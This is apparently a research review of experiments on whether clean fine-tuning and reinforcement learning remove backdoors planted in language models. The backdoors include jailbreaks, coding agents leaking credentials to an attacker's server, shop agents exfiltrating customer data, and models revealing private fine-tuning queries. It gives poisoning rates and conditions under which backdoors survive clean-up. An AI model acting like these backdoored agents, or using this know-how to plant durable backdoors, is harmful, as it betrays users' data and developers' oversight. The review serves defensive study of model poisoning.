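Sanderson and colleagues claim that clean training only deactivated the jailbreak. Their evidence comes from runs in which they poisoned the later data too. In the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave an attack success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the pairs gave 100%. They treat these as equal amounts of poisoning, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the number of poisoned examples differed.

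With PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data as well as the SFT data produced a working jailbreak in the three larger models. In the smallest model, the combination failed even with 10% of the reward data poisoned. None of these runs included a clean training stage after the poisoned SFT.

In another experiment, the researchers planted the jailbreak during SFT, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. Clean DPO largely suppressed the jailbreak in both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, and the later PPO stage did not restore it.

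That result suggests that clean DPO removed this jailbreak rather than deactivating it, but PPO is too weak a test to settle the question. PPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and after clean DPO the model hardly ever complied. Supervised retraining would be a more sensitive test because it trains the model directly on compliant responses.

### A credential leak that safety data never mentioned

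Zhan and colleagues planted a behavior that no safety objective addressed. Their models were coding agents, which fix bugs by reading files and running commands. When a certain comment appeared in the code or the task description, the agent ran a command that sent a file of passwords and access keys to the attacker's server.

The researchers planted this behavior in Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model. They then trained the models as a developer unaware of the backdoor might, with 3,000 steps of SFT on 5,000 records of successful bug fixes, followed by 150 steps of GRPO on 1,600 programming tasks. The GRPO reward gave full credit for a fix that worked and partial credit for one that resembled the correct fix.

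The table gives the ASR on 100 triggered prompts. The trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work in the main test and at the earliest possible point in a second test.

| Model | Before clean training | After SFT | After RL | Early trigger, after SFT | Early trigger, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
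| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

SFT accounted for most of the drop in password leaks, although its data contained no trigger, no stolen passwords and no refusals. Clean training can therefore weaken a behavior that is absent from its data. A plausible reason is that the agent learned from each bug-fixing record which commands to run at each point in its work, and this habit carried over to prompts with the trigger.

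But the leak did not disappear, and more training on the same data hardly reduced it. Another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 records lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate (ASR) only from 20% to 17%. The researchers then trained a model saved near the end of that run for 3,100 steps on 4,871 records it had not seen, and the ASR fell to 2%.

New data therefore seem to matter more than extra passes over old data. A model that already reproduces its training examples well has little left to learn from them, so further training changes it less. However, the new records came from failed attempts at fixing bugs and the old ones from successful attempts, so something about the failures, rather than their newness, might have weakened the leak.

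The results differed substantially in an earlier version of the experiment, which used the same training procedures but divided the data differently, with some overlap between the sets. After SFT, the ASR was 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20% in the main experiment, and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 8%. The paper does not isolate the cause. A developer could hardly use either version to predict how much of a backdoor would remain.

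The 30-billion-parameter model's 7% ASR after SFT should be read with caution because planting the backdoor badly damaged the model. Its success on a standard set of programming tasks fell from 33.7% to 6.7%, and clean training did not restore it, so an attacker could hardly pass the model off as a good one.

### Why task rewards left the leak alone

RL changed the ASR by at most one percentage point in the main test. In the early-trigger test, the ASR rose from 6% to 12%, but that is six more successes on 100 prompts, which could easily be chance. Zhan and colleagues also prepared versions of the backdoor to resist fine-tuning. These kept an ASR of 21% to 74% after SFT, and RL changed those rates by at most two points in the main test.

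*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with a much stronger backdoor. The agent, built on Qwen2.5 7B, handled customer requests for an online shop by calling software tools. The researchers used 200 poisoned examples, or 5% of the number of clean ones, to train it to make a tool call that sent the customer's data to an outside server. They then ran GRPO on 200 clean tasks, with a reward of one for completing the task and zero otherwise.

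| Training | Tasks completed | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned SFT | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| One pass of GRPO | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| Two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| Three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

GRPO made the agent clearly better at its job but removed none of the backdoor. The trigger never appeared during this training, so nothing prompted the agent to leak data. Even if it had appeared, the reward would not have penalized a leak, because an agent can send a customer's address to an attacker and still complete the order. GRPO also barely changed the planted command in Hu and colleagues' agents.

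The absence of the trigger cannot be the whole explanation, because Sanderson and colleagues' clean PPO also lacked the trigger and still brought the jailbreak close to zero. Its prompts included harmful requests, and the reward model favored safe replies to them, so the training was relevant to the planted behavior even without the trigger. By contrast, rewards for fixing bugs or completing orders had nothing to do with leaking data. A related reward is not always enough, however, since RL with a safety reward had mixed results in *Sleeper Agents*.

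In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, RL also had less opportunity than SFT to change the weights. Its learning rate was a hundredth of SFT's, and it ran for a twentieth as many steps. As a rough estimate, RL could therefore move the weights about a two-thousandth as far. We can't tell from this experiment whether RL spares backdoors because of how it works or because the learning rate was so low and the run so short. Sanderson and colleagues' PPO used a much higher learning rate and, in the three-stage runs, continued for 7,500 steps.

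### When clean SFT fails on an agent

SFT does not always weaken such leaks either. Boisvert and colleagues gave backdoored agents further SFT on clean data, and the attack success rate stayed above 90% for tool-using agents and at 100% for web-browsing agents. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, SFT had cut a similar leak to between 7% and 20%.

One possible explanation is the clean data used to train the tool-using agents. Boisvert and colleagues used sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, but only 70 examples in each set involved the tested task, handling airline bookings. The rest were general tool calls from another collection. Zhan and colleagues trained their agents on the same kind of bug fixing as in the test.

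Coverage cannot explain why the backdoor in the web agents survived. The clean data came from the same collection as the poisoned data, with the malicious examples left out. A developer who didn't know the trigger could hardly find a closer match, yet the backdoor still worked every time.

Some of the gap may come from how the two teams counted successes. Zhan and colleagues checked a single response to each triggered prompt. Boisvert and colleagues let the agent work through a whole task and counted a success if it leaked the data at any point. Repeated chances, like Hu and colleagues' 32 tries per prompt, can give a weakened backdoor a high score. For example, a leak with a 20% chance at each of ten independent steps would occur in 89% of tasks.

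The strength of the link between the trigger and the malicious action probably matters too. Poisoned examples made up 50% of the tool-use data and 25% of the web data in these runs, far more than the 5% that had already given the tool-using agent an ASR of 99.7%. But Zhan and colleagues also used one malicious example for every clean one, so a high share of poison does not by itself make a leak survive. The probability of the malicious action before clean training would be a better measure of the link's strength, since two backdoors with 100% ASR can differ greatly in that probability.

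### Fine-tuning that feeds the backdoor

In the cases so far, clean training either weakened a backdoor or left it alone, but it can also give the backdoor new data to reveal. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the persistent jailbreak, planted a behavior that makes a model repeat queries from its own training. If a developer later fine-tunes the model on private data, the model can reveal queries from that data. In the pretraining experiment, by contrast, prompt extraction made the model repeat the prompt in front of it.

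The researchers used two Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. After planting the backdoor, they fine-tuned each model as a developer would, on 5,000 examples of either general instructions or a mixture that included questions about finance. Over 99% of the queries in these examples did not appear in the attacker's data, so a model that repeated them must have learned them from the developer's data.

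In the most successful realistic test, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word, and 94.9% with some advance knowledge of how the queries began. These rates are the share of queries an attacker could collect from a large number of responses, not the chance that any one response contains a real query.

In one comparison on Qwen2.5 7B, the same request recovered 39.6% of the queries from the backdoored model and 9.1% from a model given the same fine-tuning without the backdoor. The difference reflects the backdoor's contribution, but even ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model able to repeat some of its private data.

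More fine-tuning is a poor defense against this backdoor. The researchers found that extra passes over the developer's data could increase extraction because the model learned the queries more thoroughly. They also report that the backdoor survived later safety alignment. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example, reduced the leakage but made the model considerably less useful.

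The attack depends on whether the developer trains the model to predict the queries as well as the answers. Many training tools do this, and several do so by default. Training on the answers alone would remove much of what the backdoor relies on, though it might not stop every leak.

The developer's training strengthened this backdoor by supplying the content it exposed, although the same process weakened Zhan and colleagues' leak. The common explanation, that the backdoor survived because safety data don't cover repeated queries, doesn't account for the gain, since a lack of coverage would at best leave the backdoor as strong as before.

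### Clean-up aimed at the planted behavior

None of the developers in these experiments knew what to look for, but in a 2026 comparison of clean-up methods, researchers gave the developer that knowledge. They trained models to follow a planted cue in multiple-choice questions. The cue was either code or a hidden label that indicated a supposedly correct answer, or the opinion of an invented authority. The models followed it almost every time and hardly ever mentioned it.

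The clean-up data came from the same pool of questions and contained the same cues, now paired with the correct answers. The researchers applied SFT, DPO, GRPO and PPO to Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. The table gives the average drop, in percentage points, in how often the models chose the planted answer.

| Clean-up method | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
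| SFT | 69 | 92 | 89 |
| GRPO | 0 | 37 | 0.2 |
| PPO | 0 | 42 | 0.7 |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 24 |

Across the nine combinations of model and cue, the mean drop was 83 points for SFT and 13 points for the two RL methods. For DPO, the drop was about one point in eight of the combinations and 68 points in the ninth, where GPT-OSS 20B had learned to follow the hidden label.

The averages for RL hide an all-or-nothing pattern. With the code cue, GRPO lowered the Llama model's rate by 82 and 77 points in two runs and by nothing in a third, which differed only in its random seed. GRPO draws a group of n responses to each prompt and gives response i the advantage

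Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / standard deviation(r₁, …, rₙ)

where rᵢ is its reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in the group follows the cue, all the rewards are the same, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The researchers sampled eight responses to each of 30 prompts to see whether the answers varied. If a model follows the cue 90% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 57% chance of containing at least one other answer (1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57). If it follows the cue 99.9% of the time, that chance is below 1%. The Qwen model always gave the planted answer, even at a setting that makes responses far more random than usual.

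RL can fail to remove a planted behavior even when the trigger appears in training. If the model responds to the trigger the same way every time, RL has no higher-scoring response to reinforce. SFT avoids this problem because its examples contain the right answer even if the model would never have produced it.

SFT worked even when the clean-up data did not contain the cue. After DPO, the models still followed the cue on about 89% of new questions. Ordinary SFT meant only to improve their abilities lowered that to 36%, within the 33% to 44% range for models that had never learned to follow the cue. A further round of ordinary DPO raised the rate to 96%.

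The GPT-OSS 20B results are weaker evidence about planted behavior than they appear in the table, because the model already chose the suggested answer on 88.5% to 98% of questions before it was trained to follow the cues. That training added at most about ten points, so SFT mostly removed a tendency the model already had. The same is true of DPO's one success, which cut the rate from 99% to 31%, but further ordinary DPO brought it back to 90.5%, close to the original model's 88.5%.

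### A second test of SFT and GRPO

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with harder questions and models that reasoned before answering. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without the cue, and measured how often adding the cue made it switch to the planted answer. They did not test DPO.

| Clean-up method | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3 4B |
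|---|---|---|
| Original model, before planting | 26.1% | 19.8% |
| After planting | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| SFT | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 74.8% |
| Short SFT, then GRPO | 7.2% | 1.3% |

SFT again removed the planted habit from both models, and this time GRPO also removed it from the larger one. The larger model's habit was less rigid than in the earlier comparison, so some of its responses were correct and GRPO could reinforce them. On Qwen3 4B, GRPO failed to remove the habit and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 46.8% to 25.1%. GRPO succeeded when a short course of SFT first got the model to produce some correct answers, but accuracy on ordinary questions was still only 40.8%.

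Further training on data unrelated to the cues also removed most of the planted behavior from the failed Qwen3 model. After the researchers trained it on 6,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems, the rate at which it switched to the planted answer fell from 74.8% to 5.2%, and its accuracy recovered to 50.8%.

He and colleagues then retrained the cleaned models on examples of the planted behavior, a test that most studies of backdoor survival leave out. After 2,000 examples, GPT-OSS 20B showed the behavior on 35.5% of questions if SFT had cleaned it and on 36.3% if GRPO had. The original model had reached 70.3% after training on the same number of examples. Unless the training settings differed, the cleaned models relearned the behavior more slowly than the original model had learned it, which suggests that both methods removed the behavior rather than only suppressing it.

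A new variant of GRPO starts some responses partway through a cached example of cheating, so that the model has to practice recovering. On GPT-OSS 20B, it lowered the cheating rate to 2.0%, but the rate rose to 21.8% after the same retraining. On Qwen3 4B, SFT held up better than this variant after retraining on 2,000 examples.

The ranking of methods changed again when the unwanted behavior had no cue. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made GPT-OSS 20B give harmful answers to 29.5% of open-ended questions. SFT on general safety examples cut this to 3.8%, and a short course of SFT followed by GRPO cut it to 3.2%. After training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 14.8% with SFT alone but only 6.3% with SFT and GRPO. SFT's advantage in the other tests may depend on examples that show the right answer in exactly the situation where the model misbehaves.

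### Why DPO removed a jailbreak and left a cue

DPO almost entirely stopped Sanderson and colleagues' jailbreak but had practically no effect on the planted cues in the smaller models. If removal depended on the trigger appearing in the clean-up data, we would expect the reverse, because the clean-up data for the cues contained the cues, while the preference pairs used against the jailbreak never contained its trigger.

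How consistently the models misbehaved is a better candidate, because of what DPO measures. For each pair, let Δ be the increase, since the start of DPO, in the natural logarithm of the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The loss is

−log σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and β is a setting that determines how large a change is enough. The loss depends on how far the odds have moved. It takes no account of which response is now more likely.

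Suppose that only two responses are possible, that β is 0.5, and that training multiplies the odds of the good response by 10,000. The loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.01, so the model has little left to learn from that pair. If the good response started with a probability of 10%, its probability is now 99.9%. If it started at one in 100 million, it has reached only one in 10,000, and a user will still see the planted response almost every time.

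The jailbreak was probably closer to the first case. Its attack success rate was above 90% at the 2% dose, so the models may still have refused some requests, and they presumably refused more at the lower dose used in most of the DPO runs. They also refused almost all the same requests without the trigger, so refusal was already a well-established response. In contrast, the cue-following models chose the planted answer 100% of the time and showed almost no variation under sampling.

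This account is weaker for the planted-cue experiments that used smaller values of β. With a β of 0.01, the same change in the odds would lower the loss only to 0.65, so training should have kept changing the odds. Yet DPO still had no visible effect in the smaller models, even after ten passes over the data. Perhaps ten passes were too few, or DPO changed the wording of the answers without changing the choice. Consistency also doesn't easily explain why clean DPO stopped the jailbreak in the smallest Qwen3 model at the 4% dose, where compliance was probably more consistent.

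The two tests also required different things of the model. Refusing is a single general habit that can stop a jailbreak on every request, and any refusal counts as a success. To stop following a cue, a model has to reject the answer given in the prompt and work out another, which differs from question to question. The scoring also affects the results. Before anyone had planted a backdoor, GPT-OSS 20B followed cues on about 90% of questions in one cue experiment and 26% in the other, so a rate from one test is a poor guide to the rate in another.

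An experiment could separate these explanations by planting the same jailbreak at several strengths and running DPO on each version, with and without the trigger in the preference pairs. It would need to measure the probability of refusal as well as ASR, because that probability can rise ten-thousandfold while ASR stays at 100%. If DPO raised the probability by a similar factor each time but changed behavior only in the weaker versions, the starting strength would explain the conflicting results. If DPO removed even the strongest jailbreak, the more likely cause would be the difference between refusing a request and solving a question.

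## Why clean training erases some behaviors and spares others

Clean training data rarely contain a planted behavior or its trigger, so they can affect the behavior only indirectly, by changing weights it depends on. For a single small training step, a short calculation gives the effect on the backdoor. The calculation also lets researchers define "conflict" with clean training before looking at the results.

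### One step of clean training

The calculation uses two losses. The clean loss measures how poorly the model predicts the responses in the developer's data. The backdoor loss, L_bd, measures how poorly it predicts the target behavior on triggered inputs. L_bd is the average of −log p over many such inputs, where p is the probability the model gives the target response, so a strong backdoor has a low L_bd.

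Each loss has a gradient, which lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. Call the two gradients g_clean and g_bd, all the weights together θ, and the learning rate η. A step of clean training moves the weights a short way against the clean gradient:

θ′ = θ − η g_clean

For a small step, the backdoor loss changes by approximately its own gradient times the movement of the weights:

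L_bd(θ′) − L_bd(θ) ≈ g_bd · (θ′ − θ) = −η (g_bd · g_clean)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients' entries for each weight and adds the results. Zhan and colleagues use this formula to explain why clean SFT weakened the password leak in their coding agents.

If the inner product is negative, the two goals conflict and the clean step weakens the backdoor. If it is close to zero, the goals are unrelated and the backdoor stays as it was. If it is positive, the goals are aligned and the clean step strengthens the backdoor. This can happen even with harmless data. For example, training an agent to write well-formed commands could also make it better at writing malicious ones.

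The inner product equals the lengths of the two gradients multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. It can be close to zero because the gradients are nearly perpendicular or because one of them is very short. Whether or not the clean data are about safety, the clean gradient is short when the model already fits those data, and the backdoor gradient is short when the backdoor already works almost perfectly.

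### Strength and compatibility in coding agents

Zhan and colleagues derive two measurements from the formula. Strength is −log L_bd, with a tiny constant included to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Compatibility is the inner product divided by the length of the backdoor gradient, so a negative value means that clean training opposes the backdoor.

| Model | Strength before clean SFT | Compatibility before clean SFT | ASR after clean SFT |
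|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

Compatibility was negative in all three models, and clean SFT weakened all three backdoors. The 7-billion-parameter model, which had the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, kept the most of its backdoor. However, three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers measured compatibility on a stand-in for the developer's data.

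A strength of 10.9 means the model typically gave the whole malicious command a probability of about 99.998%. At a strength of 4, the probability would still be about 98%. An ordinary test would show an attack success rate (ASR) near 100% in both cases.

To test the two factors separately, Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored agent and gave each the same clean SFT. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, ASR after SFT ranged from 23% for the weakest to up to 95% for the strongest. In two other groups, where strength hardly varied, ASR generally rose with compatibility. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a backdoor whose gradients agreed more closely with those of clean training kept its ASR of 100%, while the ASR of a less aligned one fell to 70%.

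Two other variants of the 7-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command on 99% and 87% of inputs without the trigger. Both had negative compatibility, and their attack success rate fell to zero during the first pass over the clean data. The comparison doesn't show whether the untriggered commands or the negative compatibility mattered more, but the two are closely related. A backdoor that appears without its trigger produces errors on ordinary inputs, which clean training can correct directly.

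The formula describes one small step, but the developer's SFT took 3,000 steps. Both gradients change as the weights move, and the agents' ASR rose and fell during training. Strength and compatibility also depend on the same weights, so the researchers could only approximately hold one constant while varying the other. Developers usually train with Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so the real step is not a simple multiple of the gradient. The two measurements can help compare backdoors before SFT, but they can't predict the final ASR, and Zhan and colleagues do not extend them to RL.

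### An illustration with two numbers

In this invented example, a model gives either a good response or a bad one, and the bad one has probability σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is called a logit. On relevant prompts, z equals a without the trigger and a + b with it. Clean data do not contain the trigger, so clean training can change a but not b. When the model trains on the good response, the slope of the loss with respect to a is σ(a), the probability of the bad response without the trigger.

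For a jailbreak backdoor, the relevant prompts are harmful requests. A base model has not learned to refuse these, so *a* starts at 1. For a gibberish backdoor, every request is relevant, and the model almost never answers an ordinary request with random characters, so *a* starts at −8.

| | Jailbreak | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| a before clean training | 1 | −8 |
| b throughout | 3 | 14 |
| Bad response without the trigger, before | 0.73 | 0.0003 |
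| Bad response with the trigger, before | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| a after clean training | −6 | −8.13 |
| Bad response with the trigger, after | 0.05 | 0.997 |

The gibberish backdoor survives because the gradient on a from clean training is only about 0.0003. The same amount of training that moves a from 1 to −6 in the jailbreak case moves it by about 0.13 in the gibberish case.

Clean training conflicts with both backdoors, in the sense that the inner product of the two gradients, −σ(a) × (1 − σ(a + b)), is negative for any a and b. Its initial value is about −0.013 for the jailbreak and −0.0000008 for gibberish, so the conflict with gibberish is about 16,000 times weaker, far too weak to matter. Clean training corrects mistakes the model makes without the trigger, and this model hardly ever produces gibberish without the trigger.

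The jailbreak's b is still 3 after safety training, so the trigger still multiplies the odds of compliance by about 20. But the starting odds are now so low that the model usually refuses even when the trigger is present. Safety training would then have suppressed the jailbreak without making the model unlearn it. Any later training that moves a back to 1 would restore the triggered probability of compliance to 0.98, even if the training data never included the trigger.

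The jailbreak would have survived safety training if its trigger had been stronger. If b had been 14, the probability of the jailbreak with the trigger present would still be σ(8), or 0.9997, after training that opposed the behavior on every harmful request. The hostile phrase in *Sleeper Agents* may be such a case, since adversarial training eliminated it only on prompts without the tag.

Adding a pirate answer as a third possible response can explain the effect of pirate training in the later replication. Suppose the hostile phrase replaces gibberish as the bad response, with the same score of 6 relative to a normal answer on triggered prompts. If pirate training raises the pirate answer's score to 10 on all prompts, the phrase's probability on triggered prompts falls to about 2%. The gradient was large at first because the model's answers matched none of the pirate examples. Training the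 model to talk normally again lowers the pirate score, and the phrase returns, as it did in the experiment.

### Whether the trigger keeps its own place in the model

In the illustration, the trigger has a parameter that clean training cannot change. In a real network, triggered and untriggered inputs pass through the same weights, and the evidence is mixed on how separately the network processes them.

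*Conditional misalignment* (2026) discusses Soligo and colleagues' finding that broad misbehavior and misbehavior limited to certain topics correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity. Training could therefore suppress one and leave the other. But it also discusses Lasnier and colleagues' finding that the triggers for language-switching backdoors largely activate the same attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that normally encode the output language. If a trigger uses components the model already relies on for ordinary behavior, training on untriggered examples can affect the backdoor too. This may be why training on German questions with English answers suppressed Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor.

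Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained tool-using agents built on Qwen3 8B to write a phrase showing that they had recognized the trigger and then carry out a malicious action, such as transferring money. They then planted a second backdoor in each agent and trained the agent to stop acting on it, hoping to remove the first as a side effect.

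In one version of this clean-up, the agent learned to acknowledge the second trigger, decline the malicious action and finish the user's task. All three models tested this way stopped taking the malicious action but still recognized the trigger every time. Clean-up can therefore remove the action without removing recognition, although it is unsurprising that recognition survived, because the clean-up examples included the recognition phrase.

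Huang and colleagues' analysis of one agent's internal activity is more relevant to the first backdoor, whose trigger the clean-up never used. They translated each layer's activity into the words it made more likely. After the clean-up, the agent behaved normally when given the original trigger, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the top ten in some middle layers, which they interpret as traces of recognition. But before the clean-up, similar words were also prominent when the agent read a harmless input. The traces may therefore reflect how heavily the agent had practiced the phrase rather than a working link between the trigger and the action.

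### How SFT, DPO and RL run out of gradient

In the illustration, clean training stops having an effect once the model answers ordinary prompts correctly. This describes SFT, but DPO and RL lose their gradients for different reasons.

For a prompt x and a wanted response y made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the SFT loss is

L_SFT = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

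where π is the probability that the model gives each token after the text before it. Raising the score of an unwanted token increases this loss at a rate equal to that token's probability. Once the model gives every wanted token a probability near 1, the example is fitted and has almost nothing left to teach.

Extra passes over the same records hardly reduced Zhan and colleagues' password leak, and training on secure programs changed little in Tran and colleagues' models, probably because the models had already fitted those examples. This may also be why the backdoor in Boisvert and colleagues' web agents survived clean SFT. The clean data came from the same collection as the poisoned data, so the agents had probably fitted much of it already.

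DPO's loss is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is how far training has moved the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, gives the size of the gradient as β(1 − σ(βΔ)) times a term that depends on the two responses. The first factor starts at β/2 for every pair, whether or not the model already favors the preferred response, and shrinks as training raises the odds of that response. With a β of 0.5, a ten-thousandfold increase in the odds cuts the factor to about a fiftieth of its starting value, and the margin between the responses is saturated.

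This difference matters for the jailbreak that Sanderson and colleagues planted during SFT, which clean DPO almost entirely stopped. Their models already refused almost every harmful request without the trigger, so the illustration would predict a tiny gradient and a surviving backdoor. But DPO keeps lowering the odds of compliance even when the model already refuses. Suppose a starts at −6 and b is 10, so the triggered model complies 98% of the time. If DPO then lowers the odds of compliance ten-thousandfold, a falls to about −15, and the triggered probability falls to about 0.5%. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data also came from a different dataset than their refusal examples, so the models may have had new refusals to learn.

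DPO would not have the same effect on gibberish. Both responses in a typical preference pair are coherent, so comparing them provides no training signal about random characters. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues planted survived DPO, as expected.

A model learns nothing from a prompt under GRPO when every response in the group earns the same reward, as happened in the planted-cue experiments. Most backdoors pose the opposite problem, because the trigger is missing and the planted behavior hardly ever appears. The highest rate that Hu and colleagues measured without the trigger was 0.06% of responses. Even at that rate, only about one in 200 groups of eight responses would contain the planted command.

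In Sanderson and colleagues' setup, PPO maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model that SFT produced. If an attacker poisoned SFT, that model contains the backdoor. The penalty applies only to the training prompts, which lack the trigger, so it doesn't protect the backdoor directly. But it limits how far ordinary behavior can move, and so how much of a change can carry over to triggered prompts. The jailbreak still disappeared under clean PPO, probably because the reward model still scored some refusals higher than others, so training could keep reinforcing refusals.

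### What instruction tuning forgets anyway

Instruction tuning also erases some things that nobody planted. The amount it erases is a rough baseline for how much of a planted behavior clean training should erase if it has no special effect on planted behaviors.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. A question counted as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before and incorrectly after. This count can be high even when average accuracy barely changes, because gains on other questions offset the losses.

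The researchers also subtracted an estimate of the effect of guessing. On questions with k options, they assumed that a model that doesn't know the answer picks one at random. A lucky guess followed by an error then accounts for this share of the questions:

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

The table gives results for five instruction-tuned models. The last column divides the forgotten share by the known share.

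| Model | Questions known before | Questions forgotten | Share of prior knowledge forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.2% | 8.5% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3% | 6.7% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 48.2% | 13.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 72.2% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5% | 10.8% | 20% |

Most knowledge therefore survives instruction tuning, so it is not surprising that a planted behavior unrelated to the clean data survives too. The password leak is harder to explain because its ASR fell by 80 to 93 percentage points, far more than the ordinary forgetting in the table, even though the clean data never mentioned passwords.

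Of the questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly before post-training, it got about a third wrong afterward in the "culture" category (sports and film recommendations), but only about an eighth in science and technology. Post-training also improved some answers, especially in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues point out that a lost answer may still be in the model but harder to retrieve. They gave the base models worked examples in the prompt and the instruction-tuned models none, so some of the measured forgetting may come from the change in prompts.

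The comparison with backdoors is also loose because the web repeats most facts in many forms, while a planted association may come from a few thousand documents in a similar style. That difference alone could make ordinary knowledge more robust.

### Testing the conflict explanation

According to the common explanation, whether a backdoored behavior survives depends on the subject of the training data. Safety training should erase behaviors that conflict with it and leave the rest. The table compares this prediction with results from the earlier experiments.

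| Planted behavior and later training | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish from pretraining, then SFT and DPO | Survives | Survived |
| Jailbreak planted during SFT, then clean DPO or PPO | Erased | ASR near zero |
| Jailbreak in a finished assistant, then harmless instructions only | Survives | ASR near zero |
| Password leak, then SFT on bug fixes | Survives | ASR of 7% to 20% |
| Hostile phrase, then RL that penalizes it | Erased | 100% with the tag |
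| Malicious command from declarations or from demonstrations | Same for both | 92.7% and 3.2% in the largest model |

The first two results are the best evidence for the explanation.

The password leak and the jailbreak trained only on harmless instructions are counterexamples, because the clean data erased or weakened behaviors it did not address. Broadening the explanation to include any training that teaches a different response in similar situations would not help, because gibberish would then also count as a conflict.

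The gap between declaration and demonstration poison is a problem for either version. The command, the trigger and the clean training were the same, so any conflict between the command and the training was the same too. The difference must come from how the model learned the command, or whether it learned it at all.

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) provides a similar comparison for a behavior that safety training does oppose. The researchers planted compliance with unsafe requests in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with a success rate of up to 94%. They then trained the model on safe replies from the same dataset as the unsafe ones. Safety training erased the behavior when it had been planted one way, but when it had been planted another way, it still succeeded on more than 60% of unsafe requests. The training aim and the target behavior were the same in both cases, so conflict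 between them cannot explain the difference.

### Initial strength

Zhan and colleagues' sweep, from 23% to 95%, is the clearest evidence that stronger backdoors survive better. Strength could also explain the gap between declarations and demonstrations, if the demonstrations taught the association only weakly. In the Llama replication, too, more planting generally made the hostile phrase harder to remove.

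A backdoor's strength before clean training does not by itself determine whether it survives. Huang and colleagues' backdoors worked almost 100% of the time with the trigger and never without it, yet about 56% disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the agent on a second backdoor. When an agent already contained two to four backdoors, only about 36% disappeared, although a few of these had been less reliable before the fine-tuning. Because the researchers measured attack success rate and not backdoor loss, undetected differences in strength may explain some of this variation.

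### Prompt coverage

Clean training might erase a behavior when its prompts resemble those on which the behavior appears. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse too many harmless requests, gives a formula from Ren and Sutherland that makes this idea precise. If a model trains on prompt x with answer y, the log probabilities of its possible outputs for another prompt x′ change by approximately

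−η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G measures how far the model's output for the training prompt is from the target answer. K measures how strongly the outputs for the training prompt and x′ depend on the same weights, and A converts a change in the raw scores for x′ into a change in log probabilities. For text, the formula applies directly only to the first token of a response.

Coverage mainly concerns K, but the formula multiplies K by G, so clean prompts that closely resemble the triggered ones have no effect if the model already answers them correctly. This is why the web agents' backdoor could survive training on very similar data, and why the password leak could fade when the coding agents were trained on bug-fixing examples they still had much to learn from. The 7-billion-parameter coding agent solved only 4.3% of a standard set of programming tasks before the developer's SFT and 6.7% afterwards.

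Huang and colleagues' results support coverage more directly. In 115 experiments, the original backdoor never kept its own action after the researchers planted a second one with the same type of trigger, such as another place name or another language. Either the original backdoor disappeared or its trigger began to set off the second one's action. It survived fully only when the two triggers were of different types. However, triggers of the same type also shared a recognition phrase, so the researchers had built in some of the overlap. Planting a second backdoor is also quite different from ordinary clean training.

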